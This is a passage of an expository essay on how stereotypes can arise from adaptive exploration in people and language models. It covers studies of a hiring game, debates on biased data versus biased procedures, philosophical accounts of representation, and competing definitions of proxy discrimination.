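In most of the earlier cases, the association existed before training began. Newspapers had written about more male scientists than female ones, for example, so one can read the bias as a copy of a pattern in the data. But a stereotype can also form without such a pattern, if a decision-maker learns only from its own choices and stops trying alternatives once it finds one that works.

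### How early luck divides the jobs

Suppose a manager hires janitors and doctors from two groups, A and B. Everyone has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at either job, but the manager does not know this and only finds out how well someone would have done by hiring them. For each group and job, the manager estimates the chance of success as

(successes + 1) / (hires + 2)

which is 0.5 before anyone has been tried. The manager hires from the group with the higher estimate, and tosses a coin if the two are equal:

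| Vacancy | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Hired | Result | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Janitor | 0.50 | 0.50 | A (coin toss) | success | A: 0.67 |
| 2. Doctor | 0.50 | 0.50 | A (coin toss) | failure | A: 0.33 |
| 3. Doctor | 0.33 | 0.50 | B | success | B: 0.67 |
| 4. Janitor | 0.67 | 0.50 | A | success | A: 0.75 |
| 5. Doctor | 0.33 | 0.67 | B | success | B: 0.75 |
| 6. Janitor | 0.75 | 0.50 | A | failure | A: 0.60 |
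| 7. Janitor | 0.60 | 0.50 | A | success | A: 0.67 |

After one doctor from group A fails by chance, the manager hires no more doctors from that group, and the manager never hires anyone from group B as a janitor. The failure at the sixth vacancy doesn't change this, because the estimate for group A stays above 0.5. Once the first janitor from group A has succeeded, the manager has about a 6 percent chance of ever trying group B for that job, however many vacancies follow.

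Hires from every group succeed 90 percent of the time, so the manager has no reason to notice a problem. The bias harms the applicants, and anyone who sees only the result might conclude that people from group A are not clever enough to be doctors.

### The experiments on people

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, showed that bias can arise even when a decision-maker balances exploration (trying little-known options) with exploitation (repeating what has worked). They simulated a decision-maker that uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for striking this balance. It draws a random value for each group from the success rates that are plausible given the evidence, then picks the group with the highest value, so it still occasionally picks a group it knows little about. In 50 simulated games with four equally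 helpful groups, it concentrated on one group and rated that group above the others.

The researchers then invited people to a fictional place called Toma City, home to the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In each of 40 rounds, participants picked someone to help with a small business and earned a cent if that person helped. In the main comparison, members of every group helped 90 percent of the time. Participants who chose freely picked their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite five times. Others met ten people from each group in random order. Afterwards, both estimated how often out of 100 times each group would help:

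| | Highest-ranked group | Next | Next | Lowest-ranked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 86 | 67 | 57 | 42 |
| Random meetings | 93 | 88 | 83 | 76 |

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates of the groups was 17 points after random meetings, compared with 44 after free choice.

A larger experiment with 2,005 people separated the effect of choosing from the effect of seeing the results. Some participants only watched a record of another participant's choices and results. Their estimates ranged from 89 down to 54, a slightly wider spread than among people who chose for themselves. Seeing an uneven record was therefore enough to create the impression.

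Real stereotypes often mix good and bad traits. People may see one group as competent but untrustworthy and another as kind but incompetent. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2025), the same three researchers explained this by adding jobs that resemble one another. A manager who has had a bad experience with a doctor from one group may also avoid that group when hiring a veterinarian. In the experiment, 1,310 people played a game with 20 jobs, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Those who made their own hires divided the jobs by group more than those who watched the city's mayor hire at random, and afterwards they saw larger differences between the groups in trustworthiness and competence. One participant gave Wekis mostly jobs like childcare and then rated them warm but incompetent. Participants varied a good deal, and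 many did not show such a clear pattern.

### Language models in the same game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave this hiring game to language models. In each round, the model sees a job and one applicant from each group, picks an applicant, and learns whether the hire earned a point. Every applicant again has a 90 percent chance of success. Each model played 30 games of 40 rounds with a prompt to answer directly, and another 30 with a prompt to reason first.

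To measure how strongly a model sorted the groups, Wu and colleagues divided the jobs into four classes, according to whether people associate them with high or low competence and warmth. The stratification index is

SI = 2 − average over groups of *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

and *p* is the share of a group's hires that fall into each class. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the classes and 2 if each group works in only one class.

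| Who assigned the jobs | SI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

If each group had ten jobs, splitting them seven, two and one between three classes would give the human score of 0.84. The models' average lies between the scores for an eight-two split (1.28) and a nine-one split (1.53). Tech Brew describes a model that learned that one of its doctors had failed, then avoided hiring doctors from that person's group and gave the group's members jobs as janitors.

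Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors in every family tested. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of stereotyped answers to single questions, tended to do worse in this game. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw more precise conclusions from past results. A weaker model may look fairer because past results affect its choices less. The index can also miss other kinds of unfairness, since a model that hired only Tufas for every job would score 0. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

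The models might have sorted the groups because of their names, if "Tufa" sounded more like a doctor than "Weki". But Wu and colleagues found that the jobs each group got usually changed from game to game, about as much as they did among people. They also gave the models single vacancies with no history, 400 for each model and prompt type, and report that scores of 0.03 to 0.23 were below the random level of 0.25. But that level comes from games of 40 hires. With 400 hires spread evenly over the groups, random assignment would score only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score on this test when answering directly, and its job assignments also varied least between games. The names may therefore explain some of its sorting, but they are unlikely to explain the results for most of the other models.

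In another test, the groups did differ, each succeeding 90 percent of the time in one class of jobs and 75 to 85 percent of the time in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a job 26 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems, because even a model that spread its hires evenly would have only two or three people from each group in each class, too few to distinguish a 90 percent success rate from 85 percent.

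### Which remedies worked

Asking models to reason first usually reduced the sorting only slightly. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, made a significant difference for only one of the four models tested, and that model still sorted more than people did.

Making success rarer helped more. In the example with the manager, a success rate of 10 percent would guarantee that both groups eventually got a chance at each job, because repeated failures would lower the estimate for whichever group the manager tried first. At this rate, Llama 4 Maverick's score fell to 0.31 when it reasoned first, but was still 1.23 when it answered directly. GPT-4o did best at this rate, but its scores rose again, to 0.60 and 0.82, when Wu and colleagues used more realistic success rates that varied by job.

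When the models had information about individuals, they could learn from something other than group membership. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the score by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. Most models came close to random assignment when given age and education, but Gemini and Claude still scored about 0.7.

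Telling models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, had mixed results. The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety, equal to

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in the same class of jobs)

which the model earned in addition to the point for a successful hire. Applied to the manager's second janitor vacancy, the bonus would make group A worth 0.67 + 0.5 = 1.17 and group B worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the manager would try group B. Almost every model then sorted the groups less than random assignment would, although Gemini remained biased.

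The bonus changes the model's objective but does not require it to learn that the groups are equal. In the experiments on people in *Costly Exploration*, a similar bonus, a lower success rate and making some groups temporarily unavailable all led people to hire more evenly, but had weaker effects on their impressions of the groups. A bonus also requires someone to decide in advance which groups matter. When Wu and colleagues created a game in which each group was suited to a different class of jobs, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

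### Biased data or a biased procedure

In 2020 an image-sharpening program turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. The AI researcher Yann LeCun responded that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) uses this exchange to ask whether algorithms themselves can be biased. She says Johnson (2020) avoids this question by considering only biased datasets.

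Much of the evidence from earlier cases supports LeCun, such as the newspaper articles whose removal changed the associations in word vectors. One of Wu's experiments supports him too. When the groups were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people and the jobs were ones stereotypically associated with them, GPT-4o and Gemini still sorted the groups strongly by job, with scores of 1.21 to 1.52. But this time they gave each group much the same jobs from game to game, which suggests that they relied mainly on associations from training and not on the results of their hires.

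The record of past hires was lopsided because of how someone had chosen. That record alone gave the wrong impression to people who watched someone else's game, so one could defend the slogan even for the invented groups, since the record is also data. In the same city, with the same success rates, random meetings produced a balanced record and more accurate impressions, so collecting better data would have meant changing the procedure for choosing.

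Human text may strengthen this bias in language models, but the bias can arise without it. The simulated decision-maker developed it despite having no exposure to text and starting with equal estimates for every group. In experiments on economic decisions, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done even when those reports clearly revealed nothing about people's actual preferences. They warn that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling for language models. Wu's models might have encountered Toma City in training, because the earlier research on people used the same four group names, but they also sorted the groups in the refugee game, which used different groups and a different task.

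Stinson gives other examples in which accurate data leads to unfair results. In one, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay.

She also discusses k-means, a method that divides points into *k* clusters and places a centre in each to minimise the total distance from points to centres. For example, a program might use this rule to place two clinics on a road where 100 people live at kilometre 0, 100 at kilometre 10 and two at kilometre 30. Clinics at 0 and 10 give a total distance of 40 kilometres. Moving one to kilometre 30 would leave the other to serve both large settlements, for a total of 1,000 kilometres. The program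 therefore leaves the two remote people 20 kilometres from a clinic, even though its data include their exact location. A different goal, such as limiting the longest journey, would change where the clinics go.

The unfairness here comes from the population data and the goal together, because 100 people at kilometre 30 would get their own clinic. It is not a stereotype, since the program draws no conclusion about what the remote people are like. Stinson's examples therefore show that a procedure can be unfair without biased data, and the hiring game shows that such a procedure can also produce a stereotype. LeCun's slogan is true of many real systems, but not all.

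Stinson distinguishes where a bias arises from who is responsible for it. Someone who chooses a procedure without foreseeing its effects may or may not be negligent, and saying "the algorithm did it" does not settle whether they are.

### A bias that need not be in the weights

The models' weights did not change during Wu's experiments. The text that a model read before each decision included the results of earlier hires from that game only, so a model could favour Tufas as doctors in one game and as janitors in the next. Its weights must enable it to learn from past results, but they need not link Tufas to either job. Searching the weights before a game could not reveal a link that had not yet formed, and removing stereotyped documents from the training text would not necessarily prevent the link from forming.

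Starting a new conversation removes this bias, but it could persist in the notes that many systems now keep from one task to the next. Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction between models can also introduce biases that the individual models did not have. If a company trained its next model on hiring records from such a system, the division of jobs would become a pattern in the training data, and the new model could learn it as it would any other pattern.

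## Whether these systems represent the stereotypes they act on

In the hiring game, the link between a group and a job lay in the record of earlier hires that the model had just read. In the other cases it must come from the training data, but what researchers have mostly found inside the systems is the group and not the link. The table compares the eight cases:

| Case | Group label in training | Group encoded | Group used | Separate link from group to trait | Effect of removal |
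|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age classifier | Yes, exact age | Age is an input | Yes | None, only records and a vote | A proxy can replace age |
| Word vectors | No, but the text contains "he" and "she" | Yes, as a direction | In some applications | None, only relations between vectors | Stereotyped words still cluster by gender |
| Image models without labels | No | Probably, judging by completed portraits | No internal test | No search | No attempt |
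| X-ray disease models | No | Yes, but untrained networks also pass the probe | Disputed | No search | Mixed, and gains often vanish in new hospitals |
| Chat models that reject stereotypes | No | Depends on the context | Yes, in Llama 3 | None found | Making race more prominent reduced bias |
| Models that screen applicants | No | Yes, as a direction | Yes | No search | Average gaps nearly closed |
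| Searches for neurons, features and circuits | No | Yes, in several models | Yes | Parts that contribute, none specific to a stereotype | Less bias, often with other damage |
| Hiring game | No, the prompt names invented groups | No internal test | Yes, judging by choices | Only the record of hires | A bonus for variety evened out hiring |

Only the age classifier was trained with group labels, yet several of the others came to encode the group. There is less evidence of a separate link, partly because few researchers looked for one.

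A network's representation of a group is also easier to find than a generalisation about that group. A probe for sex relies on differences in the network's activity between applications from women and from men. If the network has the generalisation that women are bad at mathematics, that generalisation is present for every application, so the probe has no difference to detect. The generalisation would have to lie in the weights, or in how one part of the network affects another. Researchers can change these and measure the effect on the output, but they first need to know which ones to change.

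Finding that a network represents a social group therefore does not show that it also represents a generalisation about that group. On Johnson's functional account, a network that encodes sex has the input a social bias needs, but the bias could still be truly implicit, with no representation of the stereotype itself.

### What it takes to represent a group

In machine learning, any list of numbers inside a network counts as a representation. Philosophers usually use the word more strictly, for a state that stands for something and helps explain behaviour because it stands for that thing. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the looser usage is empty because it covers anything that affects the processing.

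Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for when a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property of its input:

- Information: the activity carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

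The criterion uses "information" in the statistical sense. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and some internal feature is active for 80 of the women and 20 of the men. Knowing whether the feature is active reduces the uncertainty about an applicant's sex from one bit to 0.72 bits on average, so the feature carries 0.28 bits of information. The criterion is easy to meet because any amount above zero satisfies it.

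Harding includes misrepresentation as a criterion because a representation should help explain failures as well as successes. On her account, a state misrepresents an input when it leads the rest of the model to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Some older theories don't allow for such errors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Harding presents her criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

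Researchers used probes to decode race from the activity of X-ray models that detect disease, so these models meet Harding's first criterion. They may not meet the second, because attempts to remove the information about race gave conflicting evidence about whether the models use it. Researchers therefore have not shown that these models represent race by Harding's criteria.

There is better evidence of representation in the models that screened job applicants. Their activity differed between Black and White candidates, and moving it to a neutral value changed their decisions. The models could also be wrong about an applicant's race. For example, a model might treat a White man who attended Howard University, a historically Black college, as it treats Black applicants.

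But one could object that the model made no mistake about him. Perhaps its internal direction represents "has a name or a college associated with Black people", which is true of this man. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in such descriptions. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), any theory of representation has to deal with this problem, and what a state represents depends partly on how later parts of the system use it. The hiring evidence slightly favours the view that the direction represents race, since neutralising it reduced the effect of both names and colleges, but it could still represent a broader social category that overlaps with race.

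### From a group to a generalisation

In one of Harding's examples, a model reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell. When the pronoun is "he", it answers that the doctor was. The obvious explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male.

That would be a representation of one doctor in one sentence. A model could represent every doctor in its inputs as male without representing the generalisation "doctors are men". Harding's criteria cannot be used to determine whether a model represents that generalisation, because they apply only to properties that vary from input to input.

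Yetman proposes broader conditions, under which a state can represent almost anything, including a proposition. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must be able to use that information, using it must make related behaviour robust, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman drops the requirement that error be possible, because he thinks a map and the way it is used together explain success or failure. Someone who uses a map of Toronto upside down gets lost as reliably as she gets home when she uses it properly.

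The regression on age is a good test of these conditions. Its weight on age is the same for every newcomer, so it carries no information within one trained program. But the weight varies with the training data, since adding three skilled older people to the records lowered it. It also affects every answer, so it plausibly represents how age and skill are related.

The same reasoning is a problem for Johnson's own example, because the eleven records in the nearest-neighbour program, taken together, also vary with the facts and determine the answers. One could therefore argue that the whole collection represents the generalisation, although no single record does. That argument works only if a representation doesn't have to be a separate item.

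### Many facts in the same weights

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked whether people would turn out to have beliefs if the brain stores information as neural networks do. They took the everyday idea of belief to require "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states" that cause behaviour (quoted in Frances Egan, *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*). If beliefs are discrete, someone can lose one and keep the rest. One belief can also cause an action while another, which would have led to the same action, plays no part.

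Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to answer true or false to sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur". All the answers came from the same few units and weights. A second network, trained on the same propositions plus one more, had different weights throughout. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of either network corresponded to any one proposition, and that it made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused an answer. They argued that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs in the everyday sense.

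If the argument is right, a network could likewise answer "true" to "women are bad at mathematics", and mark women down, without any part that stores this stereotype. Here is an invented network with only two weights. It multiplies an occupation's two numbers by the weights and adds the results, and a positive total means "probably a woman". The input for "nurse" is (1, 1) and for "engineer" (1, −1):

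| | Weights | Nurse | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 2 | 3 | −1 |
| First weight set to zero | 0 and 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Both weights lowered by 1.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

Neither weight stores the stereotype about nurses, and setting the first to zero changes both answers. Ramsey and colleagues describe this kind of situation.

The last row, however, suggests a reply to them. Lowering both weights by the same amount removes the stereotype about nurses without changing the answer for engineers. The association was spread over the whole network but could still be removed separately, because the inputs for the two occupations are at right angles. The reply is weaker when a network stores more associations than it has dimensions, since their inputs can't all be at right angles. For example, the same change to the weights would move the answer for a third occupation, with the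 input (1, 0), from 1 to −0.5.

Another reply is that beliefs are the patterns of activity a network produces when it processes a proposition. These patterns are discrete, but they last only while the network is processing that input. A belief is supposed to persist even during sleep, and a stereotype should persist from one applicant to the next. Other philosophers deny that everyday talk of beliefs implies anything about how the brain stores them. On their view, someone who consistently acts, argues and speaks as if older people were bad with computers believes that they are, whatever happens inside the brain. A chat model that rejects a stereotype when asked about it but applies it when making decisions does not fit this description well.

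The 1990 argument by Ramsey and colleagues supports Johnson only in part. It gives some reason to think that a network can act on a generalisation without storing it in a separate place. But a generalisation spread across all the weights may still count as stored, and Ramsey and colleagues accepted that their network contained the information. They also could not rule out that someone would later find a hidden order in such networks, and interpretability researchers are now looking for one.

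### Whether "nowhere represented" has been refuted

Language models pose a problem for the claim that the stereotype is nowhere represented. GPT-4 reliably generates disagreement with the sentence "women are bad at managing people", which it could hardly do without registering what the sentence means. So the model represents the stereotype at least while it processes such a sentence.

These models also do more than compare a new case with stored ones. Yetman discusses Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to continue games of Othello from lists of moves, without being told the rules. Its developers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, then tested it on the full range, and 99.98 percent of its moves were still legal. Memorisation could not easily explain this result, which suggests that networks can extract general structure that nobody labelled, and a stereotype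 is a simpler pattern than the rules of Othello.

Some evidence suggests that researchers can change the link between a group and a stereotype separately from the network's representation of the group. Switching off certain features in Gemma-2 9B reduced racial bias in how the model paired professions with groups, but barely affected its ability to tell race from names. A link can also take a form that a search for a single neuron or direction would miss, such as the relation between the vectors for "engineer" and "he". Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that one network may contain several kinds of representation, in several formats.

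A defender of Johnson could reply that a person may know a stereotype without holding it. GPT-4 registers the stereotyped sentence it rejects, but this does not show that the same internal state leads it to give Ben the management workshop. No experiment has traced a biased decision to the state that is active when a model reads a statement of the stereotype. The result for Gemma is also ambiguous, because the researchers may have weakened one of several routes by which race affects the answer and left the stereotype unchanged. In Llama, silencing the neurons behind gender stereotypes also damaged the model's factual knowledge of gender.

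Johnson also describes biases as "more like rules guiding inductive inferences than like stand-alone belief states". A system can follow a rule without representing it, as the visual system arguably does when it processes images as if light came from above. If every lasting tendency to infer a trait from a group counted as a representation of the stereotype, no bias could be truly implicit, and her claim would be false by definition.

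Johnson suggests that such systems are unlikely to have categories matching social groups. On this evidence, she is wrong about the language models that screened applicants. Her suggestion that they contain no generalisation about the group is still open. A decisive experiment would edit only the part of the model that links the group to the trait. The edited model would still recognise from a name that an applicant is probably a woman, and it would still judge mathematical ability from an exam result, but the name would no longer affect that judgement. Reversing the link should reverse the stereotype. The edit should also work for prompts and clues to group membership that the researchers had not used to find it. None of the experiments in the table did all of this.

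### When a feature is a proxy for a group

A system with no category for a group may still rely on a proxy, a feature that stands in for the group. It can also be unclear what a network represents internally, since a direction in its activations that correlates with race might track income, dialect or the type of X-ray machine instead. Developers have to decide what counts as a proxy before they can remove proxies.

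Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, give a statistical answer. A neutral-looking feature is a proxy if it is useful, at least in part, because it indicates who belongs to the protected group. They imagine a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Many members probably have these variants in the family. If the program had everyone's genetic data, membership would stop predicting insurance claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. Giving the program data on everyone's race instead would probably leave membership as predictive as before, so it is not a proxy for race, even if mostly Black customers pay the higher prices.

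Zip codes are harder to classify. Suppose 100 people live in the north of a town and 100 in the south, and each half has its own zip code. Group A makes up 80 percent of the north and 20 percent of the south, and everyone else belongs to group B. The risk of defaulting on a loan is 10 percent, plus 10 percentage points for living in the south and 5 for belonging to group B. A program given only zip codes will predict 11 percent for the north and 24 percent for the south. Of this 13-point difference, 10 points would remain if the program were also given each person's group, and the other 3 come from using the zip code as a proxy for group.

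The zip code is a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition because part of its usefulness comes from the group. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, reads them as requiring that all of its usefulness come from the group. She concludes that zip codes would not count as proxies, because they also predict repayment through wealth and income, and she treats this as a weakness of the theory.

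Prince and Schwarcz also describe how to remove a proxy effect, using a method from a 2011 economics paper. The developer first trains the program with the protected attribute included, so that other features no longer get credit for predicting it. The developer then gives everyone the population average of that attribute when making predictions. In the example, this has the following effect:

| Method | Prediction for the north | Prediction for the south | Average gap between groups |
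|---|---|---|---|
| Zip code only | 11% | 24% | 7.8 points |
| Train with the group, then use its average | 12.5% | 22.5% | 6.0 points |
| Remove the zip code | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0 |

The statistical method removes the 3 points and leaves the rest of the gap between the groups. It also requires training data that records everyone's group, and Prince and Schwarcz worry that a firm that learns how well a protected attribute predicts its costs might be tempted to use the attribute deliberately.

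### Association plus influence

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a program as using a proxy if the result of some intermediate calculation is strongly associated with the protected group and influences the output. The association must be strong enough in both directions that one could predict the group from the result and the result from the group. Without this two-way condition, almost any program with enough inputs would count as using a proxy, because its inputs taken together usually reveal the group.

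In one example from Datta and colleagues, a bank decides on loans using people's zip codes and how interested they seem in a loan. In mostly White areas it accepts those with high interest and rejects those with low interest, and in mostly Black areas it does the reverse. If half the people in every area have high interest, the bank approves half of each group, so comparing approval rates would reveal no disparity. But the Black applicants it approves are those least likely to take up the loan. Datta and colleagues can detect the proxy because they look inside the program, where one step sorts people by area and so, in effect, by race. If the bank grouped one White and one Black area as suburbs, its use of zip codes would not involve a proxy.

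For Datta and colleagues, whether membership in the Facebook group is a proxy depends on how close the association is. Most people with a BRCA variant would not be members, so the genes would be a poor guide to membership. But if membership tracked race closely, it could count as a proxy for race, whereas Prince and Schwarcz say it is not one. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, explains that Datta and colleagues require that a feature be associated with the protected group and that the program use it, while Prince and Schwarcz require that the program use it *because of* the association. Tschantz finds no single correct definition, and warns that if correlation is enough, an auditor can flag almost any feature as a possible proxy.

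Association and influence correspond closely to "encoded" and "used". *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes two similar tests for European law, one for whether a feature can act as a proxy and one for whether a system uses it that way. The direction for race in the hiring models may well meet both tests. But Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a particular use is acceptable, for instance because a business has a legitimate need for it.

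### History, intention and meaning

Hellman reports that Johnson calls the focus on correlation a "red herring" in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). On Johnson's account, a feature is a proxy for a group if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against that group. Zip codes in the United States plausibly qualify because of redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve Black neighbourhoods. The Facebook group probably does not, since people with a genetic risk might seek each other out even in a society that had always treated them well. On this account, a feature could also be a proxy even if it does not currently correlate with the group.

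Hellman thinks all these theories describe ways people use the word "proxy", so comparing examples can't show that one of them is correct. She argues that people want to know whether they should treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the group. The answer depends on what discrimination is and on why the law protects some attributes and not others.

If discrimination means acting for a certain reason, a program almost never discriminates by proxy, because it has no reasons. The zip code and the Facebook group would be proxies only if a person chose them to exclude people of a certain race or with certain genes. If discrimination only requires that race or genes cause worse treatment, both could be proxies. Race affects where people live, which affects whether they get a loan, and genes affect who joins the Facebook group, which affects the price of insurance.

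Hellman prefers the causal view and adds a second condition. She thinks the law protects attributes such as race and sex because unequal treatment based on them tends to demean people, so a proxy must convey a similar message. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, conveys much the same message as rejecting women. Zip codes are a less clear case, but the public memory of redlining makes them a plausible proxy for race. She does not apply her theory to the Facebook group, where the answer would depend on whether charging members more conveys the same message as charging people more because of their genes.

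Some features may be part of what defines a group rather than proxies for it. The philosopher Lily Hu, whom Hellman discusses, argues that certain correlations with being Black reveal what being Black consists of socially. On this view, African American English might be more than a proxy for race in the dialect experiments. Hellman replies that this often makes no practical difference, since people should treat a decision based on a proxy as they would one based on the group.

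### What a debiasing method has to remove

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that every definition of a racial proxy assumes some relationship between race and the proxy, with consequences for how people build and regulate models. For the two test cases, the consequences are as follows:

| Account | Zip code, for race | Facebook group, for genes | What to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes, if part of its usefulness comes from race | Yes | The predictive power that comes from the group |
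| Datta and colleagues | Yes, if closely associated and influential | Only if closely associated | The step that uses the proxy, if people judge it unacceptable |
| Johnson (2025) | Yes | Probably not | The influence of features that past discrimination explains |
| Hellman | Plausibly | Depends on what the higher price conveys | The influence of features that people should treat like the group |

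Concept erasure removes any information that lets a probe predict the group, regardless of whether the model uses it or why it correlates with the group. This does not match any of these accounts. By the standard of Datta and colleagues, it removes too much from an X-ray model that encodes race without using it. By Johnson's standard, it may also miss a feature that should be removed, because it would not detect one that has no present correlation with the group.

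The edit to the hiring models resembles the second step that Prince and Schwarcz describe, since it gives every applicant the same neutral value for race. But the models were never trained with race included, which is the first step and stops other features from taking its place, so other clues to race could keep their influence. That step would require developers to train the decision model with race labels, which blind training was supposed to leave out.

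On Johnson's and Hellman's accounts, measurements inside a model are not enough to decide whether something is a proxy. If a model favours graduates of Howard University, a developer can measure how closely this preference follows the model's direction for race. To decide whether the college is a proxy for race, the developer would also need to know why Howard's students are mostly Black, or what people would take a preference for its graduates to mean.
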